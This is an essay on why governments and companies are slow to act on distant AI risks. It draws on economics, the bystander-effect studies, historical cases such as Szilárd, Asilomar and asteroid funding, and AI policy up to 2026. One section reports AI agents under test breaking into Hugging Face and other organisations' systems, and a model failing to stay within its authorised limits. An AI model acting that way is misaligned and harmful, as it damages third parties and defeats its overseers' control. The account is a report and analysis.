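Quarterly earnings targets can lead companies to cut or delay long-term work. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 senior finance executives what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than half said it might delay a new project, even if that meant losing a little value. Many executives feared that a missed target would hurt the share price and their own careers.

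The executives were describing what they might do, so their answers do not show how often companies make such cuts. But other evidence is consistent with their answers. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that publicly traded American companies invested substantially less than similar private ones, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Safety research is easy to cut because stopping it for a quarter rarely affects that quarter's sales.

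Investors in OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted years of heavy losses in the hope of much larger profits later, so quarterly pressure doesn't explain much about the leading AI developers. These investors are willing to wait for a distant benefit if they expect to receive it, but most of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe would go to people who own no shares in the company. Patient investors could therefore still prefer to spend less on safety than the public would want.

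Competition can hold back safeguards even at companies that do not discount the future. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to skip a long safety test. Skipping it would take £300 million of business from the other company and raise the chance of an accident by one percentage point. An accident would cost each company £20 billion. Each company therefore expects to gain £300 million and lose £200 million by skipping the test, so it skips whatever the other does. When both skip, their gains cancel out, and each can expect to be £400 million worse off than if both had done the test.

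In this example, persuading the executives that the accident would come sooner makes no difference, because they already give it full weight. It would help to persuade them that skipping the test is twice as dangerous, since each would then expect to lose £400 million. A law that made both companies do the test would also work, and they should both welcome it. Campaigners who assume that executives see the harm as far off may therefore put their effort into the wrong message.

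Governments can get into the same position with one another, and no court can reliably enforce an agreement between them. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build advanced AI first. In their model, the danger rose as the teams learned more about one another's capabilities, because teams that knew the race was close took fewer safety precautions. News that a rival is close to building advanced AI could have the same effect on governments, though it might also convince both sides that they need a treaty.

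Governments may also delay funding research on how to control AI systems because they hope someone else will pay for it. If one country publishes its results, every other country can use them. Each then has a reason to wait, even if all of them think the research is urgent.

When a company refuses to act alone but supports a rule that would also bind its rivals, competition is a likely reason for the refusal. A company that thought the harm was remote would have little reason to support the rule. But executives may endorse a law because they don't expect it to pass, or because smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply. Their lobbying on a bill's details is better evidence of their motives than their speeches.

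### How much evidence is enough

Institutions have to justify their decisions to outsiders, so they often demand a standard of evidence before they act. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because AI develops quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

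Any such standard implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. An agency that acts only when it is 90% sure of a harm treats an unnecessary rule as nine times as bad as failing to prevent the harm. If failing to prevent the harm would be 99 times as bad as an unnecessary rule, the agency should act whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. Few officials would defend the nine-to-one ratio for a catastrophe, but they may adopt it unintentionally if they ask for the level of proof scientists want before accepting a finding.

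A group's decision rule also affects how soon it acts. Suppose each of five ministers has an 80% chance of finding the evidence on AI risks convincing. If they judge independently, the evidence has a 94% chance of convincing a majority but only a 33% chance of convincing all five. Real ministers influence one another, so the gap would be smaller. Still, a body that needs unanimity will act late on ambiguous evidence, even if most of its members are ready.

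Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that high standards of evidence lead governments to neglect unprecedented harms in favour of those that are easy to measure. Companies also control much of the evidence, because they decide how far outsiders can study their models. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s put off regulation by calling for better evidence. Casper and colleagues want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for developers to document their systems and report problems.

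People who favour a higher standard can reply that almost any rule would pass if a frightening scenario were enough to justify it. Bad rules are hard to remove, and they take attention away from better ones. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) examined the risks of AI models that anyone can download. They asked for evidence of marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines and other tools. A model that repeats instructions from a chemistry textbook, for example, adds little risk. They found that existing research was insufficient to estimate marginal risk for many kinds of misuse.

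Marginal risk is a sensible test for misuse, because researchers can compare people who have a model with people who do not. They cannot make this comparison for loss of control of a system that nobody has built, so a government that insists on such evidence has in effect decided to wait until the system exists. Casper and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument on rules that gather information and impose little burden. *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani and another group of colleagues, also recommended more disclosure and protection for outside researchers. The dispute remains open for burdensome measures such as a ban on training larger models, which would need a justification beyond the information they might produce.

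### Waiting for a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that there will be no clear sign that advanced AI is close, after which everyone agrees to prepare, though some people who favour waiting expect one. He starts from an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room while students completed a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the student reported it 10% of the time, a figure Yudkowsky also gives in an earlier post, *Bystander Apathy*.

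If group members had acted as they would have alone, someone would have reported the smoke about 98% of the time. FORRT's open textbook chapter *Bystander Effect* gives Latané and Darley's two explanations. People in a group feel less responsible because they expect someone else to act, and they hesitate because they are unsure how others will react. Yudkowsky stresses the fear of looking foolish. Each person tries to appear calm while checking whether the others are worried, and each takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

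A fire alarm breaks this deadlock, although Yudkowsky points out that it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody will be embarrassed to leave. He thinks no advance in AI will have this effect, and that people waiting for one will keep waiting. He adds that someone with a good reason to delay should have a schedule showing what to do and when.

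The smoke experiment is weak evidence for a theory about institutions. The 38% figure comes from only eight groups, three of which reported the smoke. Bystanders also behave better in some emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study of video recordings from several countries, in which someone was more likely to step in during a real aggressive conflict when more people were around. But early signs of danger from AI are more like smoke from a vent, which could be steam, than like a fight, which is unmistakable.

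The comparison with AI has other limits. Yudkowsky's account assumes that people are privately worried but hide it. That may describe some AI researchers, but others, such as LeCun, say openly that they think the danger is remote. Their calm is an honest, informed opinion, and listeners should give it some weight. The students in the smoky room also hardly spoke, whereas institutions hold hearings and publish their experts' views.

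In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including many leading figures, signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. This made their concern visible to everyone, which is much of what a fire alarm does, but governments did not respond as people do to an alarm. Leaving a building takes minutes and everyone knows how to do it, while slowing AI development would be expensive and governments disagree about how. Embarrassment may keep people quiet in a meeting, but it explains much less about why a legislature that has heard the warning passes no law.

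One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. An institution could likewise agree in advance what it will do if a model passes a certain test, and then rehearse that response. Another reader replied that fire alarms exist because fires are common and easy to observe. Nobody has such experience with AGI, so an institution choosing a test today might pick one that a harmless system could pass or that a dangerous one would fail.

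### How groups can be more patient than their members

In several experiments, groups deciding jointly were more patient than people deciding alone. In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) offered 60 people in Rennes a choice between smaller payments sooner and larger ones weeks later. Each person chose alone and in a group of five, which held four straw polls before the final vote. Groups refused to give up any money to be paid sooner in 80.6% of their decisions, compared with 42.3% for individuals. Groups also made the same choices when the researchers asked again in later sessions, while individuals were less consistent.

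This need not contradict Jackson and Yariv, because the groups did not average their members' preferences. Many members voted more patiently in the group than they had alone. A group that settles on its patient members' view acts much like the single decision-maker in the theorem, so it can be consistent. When Denant-Boemont and colleagues calculated what averaging would have produced, they found some of the inconsistency that the theory predicts.

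A larger experiment shows how a patient minority can prevail. In *Collective Intertemporal Decisions and Heterogeneity in Groups* (Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter, 2021), 753 people chose between €10.10 at once and larger sums in four weeks. Some worked in groups of three that had to agree on every choice through an online chat, and the researchers varied how much each member would gain by waiting. Groups tended to make the choice favoured by the member with the most to gain, even when the other two had little to gain. That member was more likely to urge the others to wait, and the others were more likely to accept the suggestion. Chatting did not have this effect when people made their own decisions.

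These groups were waiting a few weeks for modest sums, with no voters or competitors to worry about. Requiring agreement also lets an impatient member block a safeguard, as the example of the five ministers suggests. Still, the results give some reason to put a person who cares about the long term on a small board that has to reach agreement rather than on an advisory panel. Shapiro found that people were also more patient when choosing for others, which is what most public officials do.

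The law can also require officials to consider the distant future, whether or not anyone feels apprehensive about it. The trustees of America's Social Security system have to report on its finances every year, and their projections cover 75 years. But Congress has no duty to solve the problems they find. In every report from 2012 to 2025, the trustees forecast that the system's combined reserves would run out between 2033 and 2035, and Congress did not close the gap. Legislators could also fail to act on a yearly report on AI risks unless the law required a response. Some countries have gone further and created public bodies to represent future generations.

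Permanent staff can keep a project going through several elections. A full term for a governor of the US Federal Reserve is 14 years, longer than three presidential terms, and many civil servants outlast a series of ministers. They can work on a safeguard while ministers deal with more urgent matters, and they remember why it began. But permanent staff may defend a project after the evidence no longer supports it. Companies can also hire away the people in an AI office who best understand the models.

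A written discount rule stops each official from choosing how much the future counts. If every department must use 3%, a minister who would personally discount at 27% cannot do so in an official appraisal, and the passage of time alone will not reverse the result. The rule is a compromise like the one Ann and Cal adopted, so it may sometimes reject a plan that everyone prefers. Its limited reach is probably a bigger problem, because officials apply the rate only to proposals submitted for appraisal, and a minister can still turn down a safeguard that passes.

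## What institutions have done about distant risks

Institutions rarely start work on a harm that is more than a decade away. When they do act, it may be because forecasters have moved the date closer, an incident has made the harm visible, or someone has a political or commercial reason to act then. If nearer dates lead to action, institutions should do more as forecast dates move closer, even when nothing has gone wrong. But in early 2025 the American government dropped much of its AI safety policy while many forecasters were predicting that AGI would arrive sooner than they had previously thought. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

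### Looking for early action

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), researchers spent 10 to 20 hours looking for people who had tackled a severe problem decades in advance, without wide support from scientists, experience of similar problems or feedback on whether their efforts were working. They chose these conditions because Alexander Berger, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought such features made AI safety work unpromising. If history contains few such successes, it matters whether people tried and failed or never tried.

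The survey scored 20 leads from 0 to 10 on seven criteria: how many years ahead people acted, how new the threat was, how severe it was, how little support other scientists gave, how complicated a prediction the solution required, how narrowly useful the solution was, and how little feedback was available along the way. The number of years counted for 45% of the total score and the lack of feedback for 23%.

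None of the 20 cases was clearly as far-sighted as the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to limit the danger from nuclear weapons, which scored 7.24. The closest, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's warning in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant microbes. AI Impacts dates the first documented resistance to more than 20 years after the lecture, but researchers had reported penicillin-resistant bacteria by 1942. Fleming was therefore describing a problem that had already begun, and his score should be lower.

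One person rated all the cases, spending about half an hour on each, and the plausible range for more than half of them extended above Szilárd's score. Six cases might qualify after closer study, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a project to develop encryption that quantum computers could not break. The ratings therefore show that clear examples are hard to find in a few hours, but not that few exist.

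Nearly everyone in the AI Impacts survey had more feedback than the researchers expected. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss, who built mountain defences against invasion, could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be common enough that AI researchers will get some too, or that AI may be unusual because the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. Each interpretation could be true of different harms, since developers can learn a great deal from a failed security test but not from an irreversible loss of control.

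### Szilárd's two campaigns

Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first atomic bomb and more than four years before anyone discovered fission. He asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret and it refused, but the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*. Historians cannot tell whether he wanted to hide the idea or to interest the armed forces in it. The patent did neither, as MIRI's *New report* (2015) concludes in summarising a 72-page case study. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commissioned the study to see whether early work on AI risk had a successful precedent.)

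Szilárd's second campaign went better. After physicists discovered fission in late 1938, he urged colleagues to withhold papers that could help Germany build a bomb. Many did, but the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a crucial result anyway. Several governments then began weapons programmes. By 1940, American journals and the National Academy of Sciences were filtering sensitive papers. MIRI thinks the secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

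Szilárd gave much the same warning in 1934 and 1939, so his persistence does not explain why people listened the second time. By 1939 the physics had become credible and Europe was at war or close to it, so we cannot separate the effect of better evidence from that of a nearer threat. The case also shows that early action can add to a danger, since he and Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 to suggest that America pursue the bomb itself. Their letter led to a government committee on uranium, though the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

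### Scientists who restrained themselves

AI researchers often cite the Asilomar conference of February 1975 as a model of foresight. Biologists had recently learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating new diseases. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a pause in certain experiments. According to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), everyone observed the pause. The conference replaced it with safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health made those rules a condition of funding.

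Grace wanted to know whether the scientists at Asilomar had acted on a distant risk, which she defined as one at least fifteen years away. She found that the risks they addressed were "overwhelmingly immediate". Researchers had already planned the experiments. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years off. The organisers deliberately left out biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people. Asilomar is good evidence that a small field can stop work quickly when the hazard is in its own laboratories, but it provides little evidence about how institutions would respond to harms expected in 2045.

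Many of the scientists wanted rules for safety, but also because they feared that legislators would otherwise write worse ones. The danger turned out to be slight and the rules soon became looser, so nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against a serious danger.

Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* compares six attempts by scientists or companies to limit a technology's dangers with little government help. Szilárd's secrecy campaign and Asilomar were the most successful. The others involved biology journals, synthetic biologists, companies that make DNA to order, and nanotechnology. Success tended to follow events that made the risk plausible, such as the approach of war, a worrying experiment or the anthrax letters of 2001. Self-governance failed in nanotechnology, which had no such event.

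The threat of government regulation also helped in several cases. So did a small field, the backing of eminent scientists, and support from journals or large customers that could exclude anyone who refused to cooperate. Four companies controlled 80% of the market for made-to-order DNA. There are six cases and at least five possible causes, many of them present together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed, and Loke is wary of drawing causal conclusions.

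He suggests that campaigners connect catastrophic AI risks to nearer problems such as data privacy and biased algorithms. The cases give only limited support for this, because the events that moved physicists and biologists involved bombs and epidemics, the same harms they were trying to prevent.

### Paying to look for asteroids

Asteroid detection is a better test, because a government has funded it for decades against a harm that may not happen for thousands of years. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. But Congress did not provide money for this, and for five years NASA spent less than $4 million a year on its whole search, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff.

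In *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, Dreier (2019) traces what changed. The table gives his figures for selected years, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NASA requested | NASA received | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 | The 2005 law was in force without funding |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 | The White House wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid |
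| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 | Congress funded the increase in full |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 | NASA proposed moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 | Congress added money for DART, a mission to deflect an asteroid |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 | NASA itself asked for DART |

The case for searching for asteroids had not changed since 2005. Dreier argues that funding came when asteroids became useful to people with other goals. NASA needed to find one for its astronauts to visit, and said so in its budget requests. He thinks the DART mission appealed to Congress because a laboratory in Maryland was about to run out of planetary missions to build.

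Other accounts credit the law or an incident. The NASA Office of Inspector General has written that NASA scaled up its search in response to the 2005 mandate. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* says that the February 2013 meteor over Chelyabinsk, Russia, which injured more than 1,000 people, "galvanized interest" in the threat.

The dates support Dreier's account of the increases he discusses. The budget stayed flat for five years despite the mandate, which suggests that the mandate was not enough to raise it. The White House had settled its 2014 request before the Chelyabinsk meteor exploded. But Congress voted on the request afterwards, so the meteor may have helped it pass. The mandate also gave NASA a target to cite once there was another reason to spend. As a space-policy lobbyist, Dreier may notice political bargains more readily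 than other causes of budget growth.

A more recent alarm shows that a near miss can change very little. In January 2025 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 above 1%, the level at which NASA must notify the rest of the government. NASA did so, and by the end of February new observations had reduced the chance to almost nothing. Three months later the White House proposed cancelling a mission to Apophis, an asteroid wider than three football pitches laid end to end, which will pass close to the Earth in 2029. According to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026), Congress saved the mission with $20 million, but it also saved many missions unrelated to asteroids.

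Progress has been slow even with the larger budget. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of the objects in the 2005 target, up from 24% in 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). One full-time civil servant oversaw the office responsible, with help from a contractor and several part-time colleagues. To complete the search, NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which will launch by June 2028, two years later than first planned. The telescope will take 10 to 12 years to reach 90%, so NASA would meet its target around 2040, two decades late.

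This delay may have been reasonable. An object of this size hits the Earth roughly once in 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact during a 20-year delay is about one in a thousand. The median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if progress is rapid. If that is right, an equally long delay over AI safeguards would carry far more risk. Governments also know what an asteroid would do and how to look for one. Scientists overwhelmingly agree about the danger, and 60% of Americans told Pew Research Center in 2023 that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Even with these advantages, the search for them received less than $4 million a year until NASA needed a destination for astronauts, so advocates of AI safety will probably also need allies with other motives.

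### Cases the searches miss

Both surveys drew their cases from internet searches and suggestions from the researchers' acquaintances, so the cases are probably famous ones. Historians, like voters, seldom notice a disaster that someone prevented. It is also easy to forget people who prepared for a threat that never came, or who tried to prevent one and failed quietly. Missing successes make early action look rarer than it is, but missing failures make it look more effective.

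AI Impacts also looked for cases where people acted under unusually bad conditions, such as indifference among scientists and almost no feedback. Dropping those requirements gives more examples. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer over several decades. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Manufacturers could replace the gases in sprays cheaply, and many shoppers had already stopped buying them. A worldwide phase-out became politically possible only after scientists found the hole and better substitutes for other uses became available.

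Loke's cases have a different problem, because all of them are attempts at self-governance. To find out whether incidents cause such attempts, a researcher would need to start with incidents and count how often no attempt followed. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 was followed by tighter nuclear regulation, but many frightening events are followed by little more than a hearing. Someone who studies only the reforms will find that an incident preceded most of them, because a large industry usually has a recent incident to cite.

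### Early money for AI safety

The first substantial money for AI safety came from donors who thought advanced AI was decades away or were very unsure when it would arrive. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute gave about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk, to 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million in 2016 to start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, and in 2017 it promised $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory.

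Freedom from political and commercial pressure probably explains these grants better than nearer dates do. A foundation has no voters or competitors to worry about, and one person can decide to spend its money on a 10% chance. Nearer dates may still have played some part, because AI was improving quickly at recognising images and playing games. No AI system had yet caused a catastrophe or come near one, so the grants weren't a response to a visible incident. The grant to OpenAI helped an organisation that later led the race the donors were worried about. It was also meant to influence an important company, and it gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on the board.

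Governments got involved after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a task force on advanced AI. That November it held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain turned its task force into the world's first AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own. Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024.

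The nearer-date explanation fits this period best, since AI researchers' forecasts shortened by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. But the forecasts changed because people had seen what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do, and ministers who read no forecasts had seen it too. The summit also suited the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, because it presented Britain as a leader in a new field. All three explanations could account for the burst of activity in 2023, so it doesn't show which is correct.

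### A veto and a change of government

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by their cost, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings, and could miss smaller models that were just as risky. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

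When Newsom vetoed the bill, he said the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not argue that the danger was too far away. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He was evidently willing to regulate, and the bill's content and the opposition to it explain the veto better than the distance of the risk does.

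Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the following month, Vice-President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to crime, weapons and national security.

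Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because he expected AI systems with the abilities of a nation of experts by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Sam Altman had written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Governments were doing less even as the forecast dates got nearer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if nearer dates made institutions more willing to act.

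A defender of that explanation could reply that governments had changed hands for unrelated reasons, and that institutions would have done even less without the short forecasts. A nearer date can also encourage corner-cutting, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the leading American ones in the same month as Trump's inauguration. The early months of 2025 are therefore strong evidence that nearer dates don't reliably produce safeguards, though they may still change what institutions do.

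The federal government's position had not softened by March 2026, when the White House published a framework that would override state AI laws and add a few federal rules to protect children. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire expected politics rather than forecasts to change this. He wrote that AI had been "a total nonfactor" in the 2024 presidential election and predicted that it would be the most important issue in 2028, once voters had lost jobs to it. He warned that the longer politicians waited, the more likely they were to respond to a crisis with a rushed law that would damage American companies and still fail to protect people.

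### The incidents of 2026

That summer, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an independent investigation by METR. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April.

Both companies briefly stopped some of their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on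 3 September.

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate the pace of AI development, and asked governments to cooperate internationally. Of these measures, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, less than seven months after weakening its pledge to pause. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators.

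After a further incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

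On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Three days earlier Trump had said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". McGuire had feared a heavy-handed response to a crisis, but the federal government's response was very light, at least at first.

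The British government announced new money for AI security in late October, including another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the decision alongside the summer's incidents. The government explained it more generally, saying that Britain would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats.

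### Why 2026?

The evidence that a visible incident prompted action is strongest for the company pauses. They came within weeks of the break-ins and stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong, and OpenAI tied its September pause to a particular event. Quarterly profits and public opinion cannot easily explain why a company would stop training its best models in the middle of a race. OpenAI's leaders had for years expected AGI soon, but forecasts alone had not led the company to stop.

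However, the incidents and the forecasts have a common cause. More capable models do more damage when they misbehave, and they also lead people to expect advanced AI sooner. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy, so it might have become more cautious that month even if no agent had touched Hugging Face. Amodei's essay responded to what had already happened, but it also gave a reason to expect faster progress, which was that AI had begun to improve itself "across the industry".

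Comparing companies helps a little, but with only three companies and several differences between them, it can't isolate the effect of an incident. Meta had disclosed no comparable break-in, and Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. But Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg might also have opposed a slowdown because Meta was behind, just as a company that was ahead might favour one that preserved its lead.

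Governments are a more useful comparison because they all learned of the same incidents and could read the same forecasts. Britain added money to an institute it had created three years earlier. The American president persuaded companies to sign a voluntary accord that cost the government almost nothing. A European Union law postponing duties for high-risk AI systems took effect eleven days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, because legislators had agreed on it beforehand. An incident may have prompted governments to act in the autumn, but local politics and existing institutions explain much of what they did.

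The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments change policy when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics come together, usually for a short time. Asteroid searches had a recognised problem and a detailed proposal by early 2010, when the National Research Council set out what larger budgets would achieve. Plans for human spaceflight provided the favourable politics. On this view, no single cause explains a policy change. Early work can be worthwhile even if it changes nothing for years, because without it governments have no inspectorate to expand and no bill to pass when an incident occurs.

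Kingdon's account is hard to test, since someone who knows the outcome can nearly always find an opening that came before it. The British funding increase is an example. The technology trade association techUK had already asked for more money for the AI Security Institute in its Budget submission (techUK, *Budget Bytes*, 2026), and ministers might have agreed without the incidents. Draft budgets from before July would show whether officials had already planned the increase and how much they changed it afterwards.

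By 2026, these institutions were reacting to harms that were no longer distant. An outside evaluator who stops an agent from attacking a website today may also help control more capable systems in 2035, but a company would want that evaluator even if it never thought about 2035. Among the AI cases, the early philanthropy is the clearest example of action on a distant harm, and the funders had unusual freedom to act.

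### Safety budgets and AI investment

Comparisons of safety spending with AI investment are easy to get wrong because the figures cover different things. The British AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release. TechUK puts the whole British package for AI security at more than £415 million, including £165 million for preventing biological harms and £130 million for national cyber defences and finding vulnerabilities. Those cyber defences would be useful even if AI stopped improving. Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round in early 2025, which is only part of the field's total funding.

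Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, mostly on data centres and their equipment. Some of this spending supports ordinary cloud computing. The figure excludes the companies' research staff and whatever they spend on safety themselves.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's search for near-Earth objects | $41 million | Fiscal year 2025 |
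| NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope | $300 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy's offer for technical AI safety research | About $40 million | Five months from February 2025 |
| Additional money for Britain's AI Security Institute | £120 million ($161 million) | Announced October 2026 |
| British AI security package, including the institute's money | More than £415 million | Announced October 2026 |
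| Capital spending by four technology companies | About $725 billion | Planned for 2026 |

At that rate, the four companies spend as much in about two hours as Britain has added to its institute's budget. This comparison does not establish that safety work is underfunded, because data centres are expensive, researchers are comparatively cheap, and one medium-sized country's contribution is a small part of what the world could spend. A funder would learn more by asking what another £10 million would buy. The money would do a lot of good if the institute has to turn away models it could test with more funding, but much less if it can't find qualified people to hire.

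The totals also don't show who controls the resources. According to techUK, OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide Britain's biosecurity programme with up to £200 million in credits and access to their models, compared with £165 million from the government. The programme will be able to do much more than its public budget allows, but it will depend on two of the companies whose models could create the danger.

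## Whether institutions keep commitments made in advance

People accept a burden more readily if it starts later. Governments and companies can use this to act on distant harms by adopting a burdensome safeguard now that takes effect some years later. But the burden becomes immediate when the date arrives, and the institution that made the rule can usually change it. In 2026 the European Union postponed duties for high-risk AI systems six days before many of them were due to take effect, and Anthropic withdrew a pledge to pause that it had never had to keep. OpenAI did apply a threshold it had set in advance, which delayed its new model by a few weeks.

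### Agreeing to a burden that starts later

Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, studied choices in which people feel they should do one thing but want to do another, such as whether to use less petrol. In four experiments on donations, public policy and self-improvement, people more often chose what they thought they should do when the choice would take effect in the distant future.

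*Beware Commitment*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, quotes the design of a policy experiment. Participants read about several programmes, including one on petrol prices. Half read that the programme would start as soon as possible, and the others that it would start much later, for example in two years. They rated how much they thought they should support each programme and how much they wanted to, then how strongly they would support or oppose it. Support was higher among those who read about the later start.

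People can have good reasons to prefer a later start. Drivers with two years' notice of a higher petrol price can buy a smaller car, so the policy costs them less. Another of the experiments avoided this problem by changing only the description of an environmental policy that would impose some costs on consumers. According to the Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *To think more ethically, stay focused on the future*, people who read a description focused on the future were more willing to accept the costs than those who read one focused on the present.

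Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, in *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later*, found a similar pattern in an online grocer's records. When delivery was further away, the same customers spent less and ordered proportionally more vegetables and less ice cream. They may have been shopping for different needs, since someone who needs a dessert tonight won't order it for next week. A charity's regular donors also agreed to larger increases in their donations when asked to start them later, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*.

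These results cover what people agree to. The best evidence on whether they keep to it comes from retirement saving. In *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi describe a company where 207 employees had turned down advice to save more immediately. When offered a plan that would raise their savings rate with each future pay rise, 78% joined. Four pay rises later, 80% of them were still in the plan, and over 40 months their average savings rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay. Take-home pay never fell, and deductions increased automatically, so employees kept their commitment unless they opted out.

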